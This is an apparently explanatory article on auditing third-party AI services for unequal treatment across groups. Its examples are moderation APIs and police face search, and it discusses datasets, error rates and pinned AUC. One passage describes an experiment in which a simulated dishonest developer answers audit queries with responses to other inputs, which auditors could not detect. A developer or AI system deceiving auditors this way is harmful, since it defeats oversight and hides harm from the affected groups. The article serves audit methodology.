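# Auditing third-party AI services for unequal benefits and harms

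## What it means to audit an AI service from outside

Many companies sell artificial intelligence as a service. A customer sends a comment, recording or photograph over the internet and gets back a score, a transcript or a list of likely matches, usually without seeing the model. In an outside audit, people who did not build the service test how well it works and for whom. Differences between groups matter because a service that performs well on average can still fail particular groups badly. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. A benchmark score in a sales brochure is therefore not an audit, even if it is accurate.

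### One request, from input to action

Suppose a reader posts a comment on a newspaper's website. The newspaper has no hate-speech detector of its own, so its software sends the comment to one that a technology company runs. The technology company is the provider because it builds the service and sells access to it. The newspaper is the integrator because it builds another company's service into its own product. The reader is the end user and controls only the wording of the comment.

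A moderation service usually returns several numbers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) studied five commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. All five return confidence scores for separate categories of offensive content. The provider controls the scoring, because it chose the training data and decided what counts as a threat or an insult. Most of the five did not disclose which version of their model was running.

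A score of 0.83 has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the score above which an output counts as a yes. The integrator usually picks it, often with little help. Jigsaw explains how to interpret a score of 0.7 compared with 0.9, while Google tells customers "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". The integrator also chooses the action. It can delete the comment, hold it for a while, put a warning on it, hide it in some countries or stop recommending it. A human moderator may check every comment, only those that score close to the threshold, or none, though Jigsaw advises against having no human review.

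Face search works the same way, with higher stakes. British police look for unknown suspects by comparing a photograph with about 19 million custody pictures, and run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The software company Cognitec is the provider. The Home Office, which bought the algorithm, and the police, who set it up and use it, share the integrator's role. The end user is the trained officer who uploads the photograph and reviews the possible matches. The people in the custody pictures have no role in the search, but they bear the consequences of a wrong match.

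Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to trace changes to the threshold in that system. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The algorithm stayed the same throughout. An integrator who blames the provider for a biased result may be right, but it should first check its own settings.

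### What an outsider can see

Most independent auditors, like the newspaper, have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts.

A provider testing its own service has no such limits. It can inspect the training data, compare versions and run tests before release. It also decides which results to share. Several kinds of privileged audit fall between these two positions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by what the auditor can see. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives full access to the model. "Outside-the-box"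 access covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the provider's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone reveal too little. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor finds only the failures that the chosen inputs trigger. The auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the model it sits on, or learn that an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, which would suggest where to look for bias. Cen and Alur agree that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developers' intentions and whether they followed good practice. But they treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the same training data or method can produce many different models. Only the finished model therefore gives firm evidence of how the service behaves. Queries also expose no trade secrets, and the same test works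 on every competitor's product, which is why Hartmann and colleagues could put the same sentences to five rival services.

An experiment has since narrowed the disagreement. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups and had an automated auditor estimate each gap. The auditor's average error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 when it could send more queries (up to 100), provided it had enough computing capacity to use them. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The result reversed when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to some other input. From yes-or-no answers alone, the auditor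 detected the swap no better than chance. These were toy models with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial service. Still, black-box access looks like a reasonable basis for measuring unequal treatment as long as the provider answers honestly.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Cen and Alur note that its rules call for historical data from the tool's actual use wherever enough exists. Such records show what happened to real applicants. Queries can test hypothetical applicants, but they don't show what people do with the outputs. For example, test photographs could not have revealed that some investigators did not know a face match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it. British police inspectors reported this in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective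 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog's summary of a Guardian story.

### Counting the errors

The service scores 100 invented posts, 50 hateful and 50 harmless. Half of each kind are about group A and half about group B. The integrator removes every post that scores above a single threshold.

| | All posts | About group A | About group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, removed | 40 | 23 | 17 |
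| Hateful, left up | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless, left up | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| Harmless, removed | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 8% | 32% |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the service wrongly flags, here 10 of the 50 harmless posts. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses, here 10 of the 50 hateful posts. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither can be calculated from accuracy alone.

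Accuracy is 80% for both groups, but the service removes almost a third of the harmless posts about group A and leaves up almost a third of the hateful posts aimed at group B. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this and report equal treatment. A group gap is the difference between two populations in a measure such as the share of harmless posts removed or the share of hateful posts left up. Here both gaps are 24 percentage points, in opposite directions. Moving the single threshold does not help, because raising it would spare some harmless posts about group A but let through more abuse of group B, and lowering it would do the reverse.

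Because results depend so much on the threshold, auditors also use ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on it. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 50 posts of each kind there are 2,500 possible pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 means that the service ranks 2,250 of them correctly, counting each tie as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

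A service with a high AUC can still work poorly as deployed. On one set of largely implicit hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 for Jigsaw's service. At the threshold they applied, it missed 75% of the hateful posts and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. The ranking was decent, but the threshold was too high for that material. AUC can also hide a gap between groups. If a service adds the same amount to the score of every post about group A, the ranking and AUC within that group stay the same, but more of the harmless posts about the group are flagged.

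Changing the threshold in the police software affected both false positives and correct matches. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, searched for volunteers' faces among about 180,000 photographs. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) defines a false positive as a case where a search for someone who is not in the database returns a candidate anyway. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9 it never happened, but the share of people in the database who were correctly found dropped from 99.0% to 91.9%.

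### Harms, and benefits too

The same type of error can do different harm in different services. In moderation, a false positive silences harmless speech, and a false negative leaves the target of hateful speech unprotected. When Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. In hiring, where "positive" means a suitable candidate, a false negative is the more harmful error because a qualified person loses an opportunity. Face search can bring suspicion on the wrong person. A speech recogniser that garbles one accent more than another gives some customers a worse service for the same price. Output can also demean people, for instance by repeating a stereotype, and then there may be no right answer to count errors against.

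Benefits need the same breakdown. A group's benefit is the share of its members whom the service serves correctly, such as applicants it rightly passes, speakers it transcribes accurately, or targets of abuse it protects. In the invented table, the service catches 92% of the hate speech against group A but only 68% of the hate speech against group B. An audit that counted only wrongful removals would miss this difference and make group B appear better off.

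NPL's figures show why an audit needs to count both false positives and correct matches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, so it would look perfectly fair on that measure alone. But it correctly found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. Whether a higher rate benefits the people being sought depends on why the police are looking for them, though it plainly does when they are missing.

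### Who does the auditing

Researchers use the term "external auditor" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor "external" only if it has no contract with the organisation under audit, while Cen and Alur use "external" for a firm that the organisation hires. It is clearer to call the first kind "independent" and the second "hired".

Academics can build large, repeatable tests. The best-known early example is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face analysis, and Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries. But academics depend on what providers allow. Jigsaw's service accepted one query a second, and one experiment on it took two weeks of continuous requests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that providers decide who gets access, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Academics also tend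 to stop once they have reported their findings. Among the academic audits of products and models that Birhane and colleagues collected, only 14% mentioned accountability in the abstract.

Journalists are more willing to push for consequences, and Birhane and colleagues judged their audits the most effective of all. They can also obtain documents, which is how the story of the police threshold came out. But they cannot compel an answer, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Civil society groups can go to court on behalf of the people harmed. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities. Such groups sometimes lack the staff for heavy statistical work.

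Some regulators can inspect records and impose fines, which nobody else on this list can do, but they first have to know that there is something to inspect. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias in the police software more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

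Auditors hired by the company they audit get the best access but are the least independent. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set its scope, and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. The paper concerns the largest AI developers, but these remedies would suit smaller ones too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

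### The choices behind a result

An auditor has to choose the datasets, the populations to compare, the definition of an error, how finely to break down the results, how many cases to test, and which version of the service to test. Each choice can change the result. NPL used photographs of 401 people, mostly from acting and extras agencies, and compared three ethnic groups. It ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and counted a false positive whenever a candidate scored above the threshold, before any officer had looked at it. It also broke the results down by ethnicity and sex together, which showed that the 5.5% false positive rate for Black people was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software because the police were using it. The company was by then selling version 5.9 and said that upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according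 to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

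## Choosing the test datasets

The choice of test data can decide the result of an audit. Jigsaw's moderation service, Perspective, ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one 97% of the time on one public dataset and 70% of the time on another. Both figures come from Hartmann and colleagues, who tested five services on four datasets in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the tests that summer. A newspaper that tested Perspective on only one of the datasets could have concluded that it was nearly perfect or that it was mediocre, depending on the dataset.

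### The four datasets

Civil Comments, published by Jigsaw, contains about two million reader comments from independent English-language news sites, written from 2015 to 2017. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), up to ten annotators (occasionally more) judged whether each of 448,000 of these comments was toxic and whether it disclosed something about identity, such as race. Toxicity is broader than hate speech because it covers anything rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, whether or not it attacks a group.

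HateXplain contains short posts by real people. At least three annotators labelled each post, recorded which group it targeted and gave their reasons for calling it hateful. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) also contains real posts but focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen focuses even more on implicit attacks. Its sentences, many of them machine-written, often attack a group without using a slur or naming the group. One example is a claim that people's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin.

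Hartmann and colleagues sampled 50,000 examples from Civil Comments, 14,000 from HateXplain, 33,000 from SBIC and 7,800 from ToxiGen, aiming for equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. For the overall tests on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they kept only examples that all annotators agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hard cases, so a newspaper should expect worse results on its own comments.

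The auditors then turned each service's category scores into a single verdict. Microsoft's service returns scores for four categories, Perspective six, Amazon's seven and Google's sixteen. The auditors collected all the scores, picked the categories that best fitted each dataset's labels, and took the highest score among those. Taking the highest score catches more hate but also flags more harmless text, and the effect grows with the number of categories. Google's sixteen include health, politics, and religion and belief. A harmless comment about a synagogue ought to score high on religion, and if that category was used, the comment would count as a false positive. The audit's appendix lists all sixteen without marking which were used, so some of Google's poor results may come from the choice of categories rather than from the model.

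For the group comparisons, they used eight target groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, women, and people with disabilities. They chose groups that they could match to the labels in every dataset without many assumptions.

Each cell below gives the AUC, then the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, all in per cent.

| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
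|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.4 / 7.5 / 8.1 | 75.1 / 44.2 / 20.0 | 72.7 / 12.9 / 25.1 | 79.2 / 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 67.4 / 58.4 / 1.8 | 52.2 / 76.8 / 4.0 | 66.2 / 50.3 / 22.4 | 65.0 / 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 81.7 / 20.4 / 28.1 | 66.5 / 61.2 / 10.3 | 68.1 / 32.0 / 42.0 | 67.0 / 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 86.9 / 17.1 / 25.6 | 87.3 / 41.1 / 8.9 | 81.1 / 9.0 / 53.4 | 87.2 / 5.6 / 33.2* |
| Perspective | 97.2 / 3.3 / 20.9 | 70.2 / 42.3 / 20.6 | 73.9 / 21.8 / 55.0 | 82.9 / 1.2 / 75.4 |

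The starred number, OpenAI's 33.2% false negative rate on ToxiGen, is almost certainly wrong. When half the examples are hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The figures for the other four services on ToxiGen fit this formula to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but OpenAI's don't. The audit gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which imply a false negative rate of 53.8%. At 33.2%, OpenAI would be the best of the five at catching implicit hate, but 53.8% puts it behind Google and Amazon.

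By the same arithmetic, about 59% of the HateXplain sample was hateful, although Hartmann and colleagues describe all four samples as balanced. The imbalance doesn't affect the error rates, since each has its own denominator, but it means the accuracy figures for HateXplain are not strictly comparable with those for the other three samples.

### A different winner each time

Which service is more accurate depends on the text and the measure. Amazon's service beats OpenAI's by more than 10 points of AUC on Civil Comments but loses to it by 12 on HateXplain. On SBIC, OpenAI's service ranks the posts better, with an AUC of 81.1% against 72.7%, but at the threshold used, Amazon's classifies 80% of them correctly and OpenAI's only 67%.

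The dataset also affects which kind of error an audit finds. On HateXplain, the services mostly erred by flagging harmless posts. Every service flagged at least 41% of these, and none missed more than 21% of the hateful posts. If OpenAI's corrected figure is right, every service except Google's flagged fewer than 17% of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen but missed more than half of the hateful ones. Auditors who used only HateXplain would conclude that these services censor too much, while auditors who used only ToxiGen would conclude that most of them protect too little.

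Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the difference between explicit and implicit hate. Their explanation is mostly right, but it doesn't fit Civil Comments, which they class as explicit. On that dataset, the four services other than Google's each flagged at most about 20% of harmless comments and missed hate at a higher rate than they flagged harmless text. The false positive rate depends only on the harmless half of a dataset, and the harmless half of HateXplain looks unusually difficult. In a separate experiment that attributed scores to single words, the words that contributed to false positives on HateXplain included "coward", "loser" and various obscenities. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the harmless examples before trusting a false positive rate.

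### Why the scores move

Perspective's documentation defines its score as the likelihood that a reader would see a comment as having a given attribute, such as toxicity. The original Civil Comments labels record the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. This is nearly what Perspective predicts, so it is not surprising if the service performs well on that dataset. SBIC's annotators were looking for implied stereotypes, which a polite comment can contain. A service that does not flag such a comment has made an error by SBIC's standard, though perhaps not by its provider's.

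How the examples were gathered also matters. In one widely used collection of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones, according to earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. A detector could do well on that collection by recognising one person's writing habits. In HateXplain, annotators labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing ordinary identity words from the auditors' list, and 97% of those containing words for Muslims. A service that flagged every sentence containing the word "Muslim" would catch nearly all of that hate, and the dataset has few harmless sentences with such words to reveal the shortcut.

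Convenience samples are common because representative ones are hard to get. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes that most studies of platform moderation rely on them, using data such as deleted tweets or the posts of suspended users. Its own audit used representative samples of tweets across eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. A convenience sample can show that a failure exists, but not how often users encounter it.

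OpenAI's results cast doubt on Hartmann and colleagues' suggestion that the longer text in Civil Comments helped every service. Its comments average 48 words, against about 19 for HateXplain and 18 for ToxiGen, yet OpenAI's AUC is no higher on Civil Comments than on either of those datasets. Civil Comments also differs from the others in its source and its definition, so comparing these four datasets can't isolate the effect of length. Cutting the same comments to different lengths would test that effect properly.

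A service may also have been trained on the test data. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on data held out from training, and only the 97.2% on Civil Comments in the table agrees with this. Hartmann and colleagues warn that leakage of test data into training can inflate results, but they don't show that it happened here. Amazon's service scored slightly higher than Perspective on Civil Comments, so Jigsaw's ownership of the data cannot fully explain the high scores. Amazon may have trained on the same public comments, or the comments may be easy to classify once the disputed ones are removed. An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell which explanation is right, but testing on comments written after the model's release would at least rule out memorised answers.

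A model can do well on even a clean held-back set by learning crude rules, because the set usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its gaps and its annotators' habits. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) showed how much the source matters by training the same language model on two different collections of tweets and testing both versions on identical sentences aimed at different groups. The two versions had looked equally good on their own held-back tweets. On the new test, one classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, and about 70% for every other group. The other classified 52% correctly for women but only 37% for disabled people.

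### Comparing groups with pinned AUC

An AUC calculated for one group alone misses a bias that raises all of that group's scores equally. Researchers at Jigsaw proposed pinned AUC in 2018 to detect this bias. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), the auditor takes a sample of comments about one group, adds an equally large sample from the whole dataset, and calculates a single AUC over the mixture. The result also reflects how the group's comments rank against comments from the whole dataset.

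Suppose a service gives every harmless comment a score of 0.1 and every hateful one 0.5, but adds 0.45 to any comment about group A. Harmless comments about A then score 0.55 and hateful ones 0.95. The ranking is perfect within group A and among the other comments, so the separate AUCs are both 1. But a harmless comment about A outranks a hateful comment about anyone else. If each half of the mixture has equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, these wrongly ranked pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of one hateful and one harmless comment (ignoring the few comments about A in the general half), so pinned AUC is 0.75.

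In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) pointed out that pinned AUC, which Dixon had helped invent, misleads when the share of hateful comments differs between groups. If 90% of the comments about group A were hateful, far fewer pairs would involve a harmless comment about A, and pinned AUC in the example would rise from 0.75 to about 0.94, although the service would be just as biased. Pinned AUC also doesn't show the direction of the bias. If the service had instead subtracted 0.45 from the scores of all comments about A (allowing negative scores), the result would again be 0.75, but the harm would be missed hate instead of wrongful flagging.

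*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore splits the measure into three AUCs. One covers the group's comments alone, one compares the group's harmless comments with other people's hateful ones, and one compares the group's hateful comments with other people's harmless ones. In the example these come to 1, 0 and 1, which identifies the fault. Hartmann and colleagues call pinned AUC the most reliable measure of its kind, but Borkan and colleagues recommend the three separate figures for real data. The audit aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples in every group, which removes most of the danger, but pinned AUC still doesn't show the direction of the bias.

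The table shows pinned AUCs, in per cent, for four of the eight groups. Each cell lists the figures for Civil Comments, HateXplain and ToxiGen, in that order. The audit gives no HateXplain figure for Latino people and no group figures for SBIC.

| | Women | Jewish people | Latino people | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95 / 86 / 86 | 91 / 83 / 77 | 95 / – / 71 | 85 / 90 / 69 |
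| Google | 61 / 68 / 76 | 58 / 31 / 49 | 73 / – / 73 | 60 / 83 / 57 |
| Microsoft | 73 / 76 / 71 | 67 / 78 / 64 | 64 / – / 57 | 60 / 75 / 49 |
| OpenAI | 79 / 86 / 82 | 77 / 93 / 86 | 87 / – / 86 | 72 / 95 / 86 |
| Perspective | 94 / 89 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 81 | 98 / – / 72 | 86 / 89 / 73 |

Two of Google's three figures for Jewish people are worse than random guessing. The 400 balanced examples about Jewish people mentioned earlier, of which Google's service flagged 385 as toxic, came from ToxiGen. According to the audit, the service's false positive rate on ToxiGen reached 99% in the worst case, and the groups affected were Jewish people and people with disabilities. If the 99% applies to the examples about Jewish people, the service flagged 198 of the 200 harmless ones, slightly more than the 187 it flagged of the 200 hateful ones. You can't see this from the service's false positive rate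 over all of ToxiGen, which was 39%.

Other group results depend on the dataset. Among the eight groups, Perspective does best for Latino people on Civil Comments but worst for them on ToxiGen. OpenAI's service does worst for LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments but best for them on HateXplain. Some of this may be chance, as the Civil Comments sample had only 130 comments about Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services moderated content about women most accurately, followed by content about Black people, but their table doesn't support the claim about Black people. On Civil Comments, Microsoft's service does worst for Black people among the eight groups, and Amazon's service, OpenAI's service and Perspective do second worst for them.

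### Why groups belong in the same dataset

An auditor who tests each group on a different dataset can miss a gap between them if one dataset is easier. Amazon's pinned AUC is 86% both for comments about Black people from Civil Comments, the easier dataset, and for sentences about women from ToxiGen. Within each dataset, the figure for Black people is lower than the figure for women, by 9 points on Civil Comments (86% vs. 95%) and 18 points on ToxiGen (68% vs. 86%).

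Auditors of speech recognition face the same problem, since recordings differ in microphones, background noise and subject. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) compared groups only within each dataset, because the dataset may affect the error rate more than the speaker's age or accent does. They tested two systems on four datasets. One system made significantly more errors for women in one dataset, and the other three showed no consistent gap between men and women. Pooling all four would have made it hard to separate the effect of gender from the effect of recording conditions.

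Groups within the same dataset can still differ. Hartmann and colleagues note that a group with more borderline examples will show more errors even if the service treats everyone alike. Partly for this reason, they ran a word-swap experiment that changed only the identity term in a sentence.

### Benchmarks, test suites and users' cases

A ready-made benchmark such as HateXplain is cheap, large and available to anyone who wants to repeat the test. An auditor can use it to show that a service misses half of the implicit hate in a collection, but it is little help in finding out why. Functional test suites help with this because each test covers one thing the service should be able to do.

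Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck this way. They began with published research and interviews with 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, listed 59 candidate abilities, and kept 29 for which they could write sentences with a clear right answer. Eighteen of the resulting tests use hateful sentences, and the other 11 use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The team produced most of the cases by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five trained annotators checked each case, and the team removed cases that drew too much disagreement, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

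When tested with the suite in December 2020, Perspective identified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Among the harmless cases, it correctly classified 98% of those with swearing, but only 4% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 16% of those that quoted hateful words to condemn them. This breakdown is far more useful to a newspaper than a single false positive rate, because the newspaper can tell its moderators to look out for readers who quote abuse while objecting to it.

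A suite's overall score is much less informative. Perspective scored 76.6%, but 68.8% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 68.8%. Equal scores across groups can also mislead. SiftNinja, another commercial service, got between 23% and 28% of the template cases right for every group, but it missed nearly all the hate.

Perspective also scored evenly, at around 80% for each of the seven groups, but Hartmann and colleagues later found wide gaps between groups. These findings can both be true. HateCheck's template cases use the same sentences for every group, so the scores isolate the effect of the group's name. In collections of real posts, people attack different groups in different ways, and a service may detect some kinds of attack better than others.

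Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on a test show only that a model lacks a particular weakness. Their cases average nine words, need no context and leave out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, but it drops the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. Public test suites also become less informative over time. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write extra training examples resembling the tests their model failed. This is sensible advice for building a model, but the model may then pass later tests mostly because it has practised on that kind of sentence.

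Users can find failures that no expert thought to test for. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that 45 people used for three weeks to look for harmful output from an image generator. It also describes earlier work in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and noticed that the figures were mostly in wheelchairs, sad and alone. In a preliminary study for *WeAudit*, participants found more when they tried prompts about places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most didn't think to do this until told. An open invitation to report problems is therefore probably not enough. A newspaper would do better to ask regular commenters about specific comments they had had removed or abuse they had reported without result.

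Contributed cases don't show how common a problem is. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday decisions in which AI agents chose differently depending on the race, gender or politics of the person they were playing. They searched for such cases deliberately, rewriting a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference, and they say the collection can't be used to estimate frequency. They then asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. In one case, agents playing women were more likely to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another thought it was realistic. People who share a stereotype may not report it, so the choice of contributors matters as much as their number.

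### Audits that disagree

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated their own test sentences instead of using an existing dataset. They combined "all" or "some" with 125 groups, a set of hateful phrases and an optional call to action. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, for a total of 958,500. They added several hundred thousand positive and neutral sentences, then tested seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large), which they asked to rate each sentence for hate.

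The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores varied least between systems for attacks on sexual orientation, race and gender, and most for attacks on people's education, class or interests. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. Hartmann and colleagues also found that providers differ widely on the same text, and these results extend that finding to groups beyond the eight they studied.

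The two audits reached different conclusions about Perspective, but their results may be compatible. Hartmann and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged just 1.2% of harmless ToxiGen sentences, the lowest rate of the five. Fasching and Lelkes name it as one of two systems that overreact to positive sentences, with an average score of about 0.1 where most of the others stayed below 0.02. An average of 0.1 is possible even if very few posts cross a threshold of 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes also included sentences praising groups such as "stupid people", which Perspective scored 0.6 on average. It is hard to call that a plain mistake, since Perspective measures toxicity and calling people stupid is rude even in a compliment.

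Scores from different systems are not on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of verdicts that OpenAI's moderation service flags sentences as hateful from a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's from about 0.63. Only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The gap in average scores therefore shows that the systems differ, but not how many posts a newspaper would lose by switching.

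The findings on OpenAI conflict more sharply. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four services using comments that Jigsaw had labelled by identity and 1,147 political comments from Reddit, with a threshold of 0.5. It found OpenAI's service the least fair, with its worst result on sexual orientation, and Google's the fairest. Hartmann and colleagues found almost the reverse, and in their word-swap experiment OpenAI's service looked the least biased of the five.

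Most of the conflict probably comes from the definition of fairness. Achara and Chhabra mainly used demographic parity, which compares the share of comments that a service flags for each group, regardless of whether the flags are right. Suppose 30% of the comments about one group are hateful and 10% of those about another. A perfect service would flag 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points, while a service that flagged every comment, or flagged comments at random, would show no gap. On Hartmann and colleagues' Civil Comments sample, Google's service flagged 98% of the hateful comments and 58% of the harmless ones, or 78% of all comments, which leaves little room for differences between groups. Achara and Chhabra also observe that it flags more than its rivals do, and that some of its sixteen categories may have nothing to do with safety.

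They also tested a later version of OpenAI's model than Hartmann and colleagues did, and found that raising the threshold to 0.7 could improve or worsen fairness. So their result shows that OpenAI's service flagged different groups at more unequal rates than Google's did, but not that it makes more mistakes about minorities. A newspaper might reasonably want to know why the rates were more unequal.

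### Combining datasets

An integrator should start with its own data. For a newspaper, this means a random sample of recent comments, labelled under its own rules, because no public dataset will match its readers, its subjects and its idea of what is acceptable. A random sample may contain very few hateful comments about any one group, so the newspaper also needs public datasets. At least one should consist of open abuse and one of implied hate, and at least one should come from somebody other than the provider under test. The harmless examples need as much thought as the hateful ones, and should include neutral mentions of each group, arguments against hate, and slang that the site's users use.

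The auditor should write down which categories will count towards a verdict before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the combination that makes a favoured service look good. Where the right match is unclear, as with Google's sixteen categories, running the test with two reasonable matches would show how much the result depends on that choice.

Results from different datasets should stay separate, because an average that weights them equally describes a mix of posts that no real website has. OpenAI's AUC averages 85.6% over Hartmann and colleagues' four datasets, while Amazon's and Perspective's both average about 81.1%. A newspaper that chose a service by that average would pass over the two services that led on news comments by more than 10 points.

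A gap that recurs across datasets is more informative than one found in a single dataset. Perspective's pinned AUC is lower for Black people than for women by 7 points on Civil Comments, 12 on HateXplain and 15 on ToxiGen. These datasets have different sources and definitions, so they are unlikely to share the same quirk, and the gap probably comes from the service. OpenAI's gap between the same two groups changes direction from one dataset to another, so an auditor should not draw a conclusion from it.

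Samples with equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments are good for measuring error rates, but they understate how many of a service's flags will be wrong on a site where hate is rare. In the two tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues used for training, only 5% to 6% of the tweets were hateful. If 500 of 10,000 comments were hateful and Perspective had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, it would flag about 396 hateful comments and 314 harmless ones, so 44% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 4% in the balanced test. A newspaper deciding whether to delete flagged comments automatically needs to know what share of flags would be wrong on its own site, which it can only work out by estimating how much hate the site receives.

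A test suite and users' reports are most useful after the auditor has the broad results. If a benchmark shows many wrongful flags for one group, a suite can help identify whether the cause is the group's name, reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse. If users report a failure that neither the benchmark nor the suite covers, the auditor can write fifty variations of it and count how many fail, then search the random sample for real examples to see how often it happens. It is worth keeping some of these new cases unpublished so that the next version of the service cannot have trained on them.

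## Choosing and labelling the populations

An audit can reveal a gap only between groups the auditor chose to compare, and only if the group labels are mostly right. Face analysis is a good example of both limits because researchers have repeatedly tested many of the same companies since 2018, with different photographs, tasks and groups.

### Gender Shades

Some face-analysis services guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of them, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing photo sets were poorly suited to comparing skin colours, because about 80% of the people in one standard set and 86% in another had lighter skin. So the researchers collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

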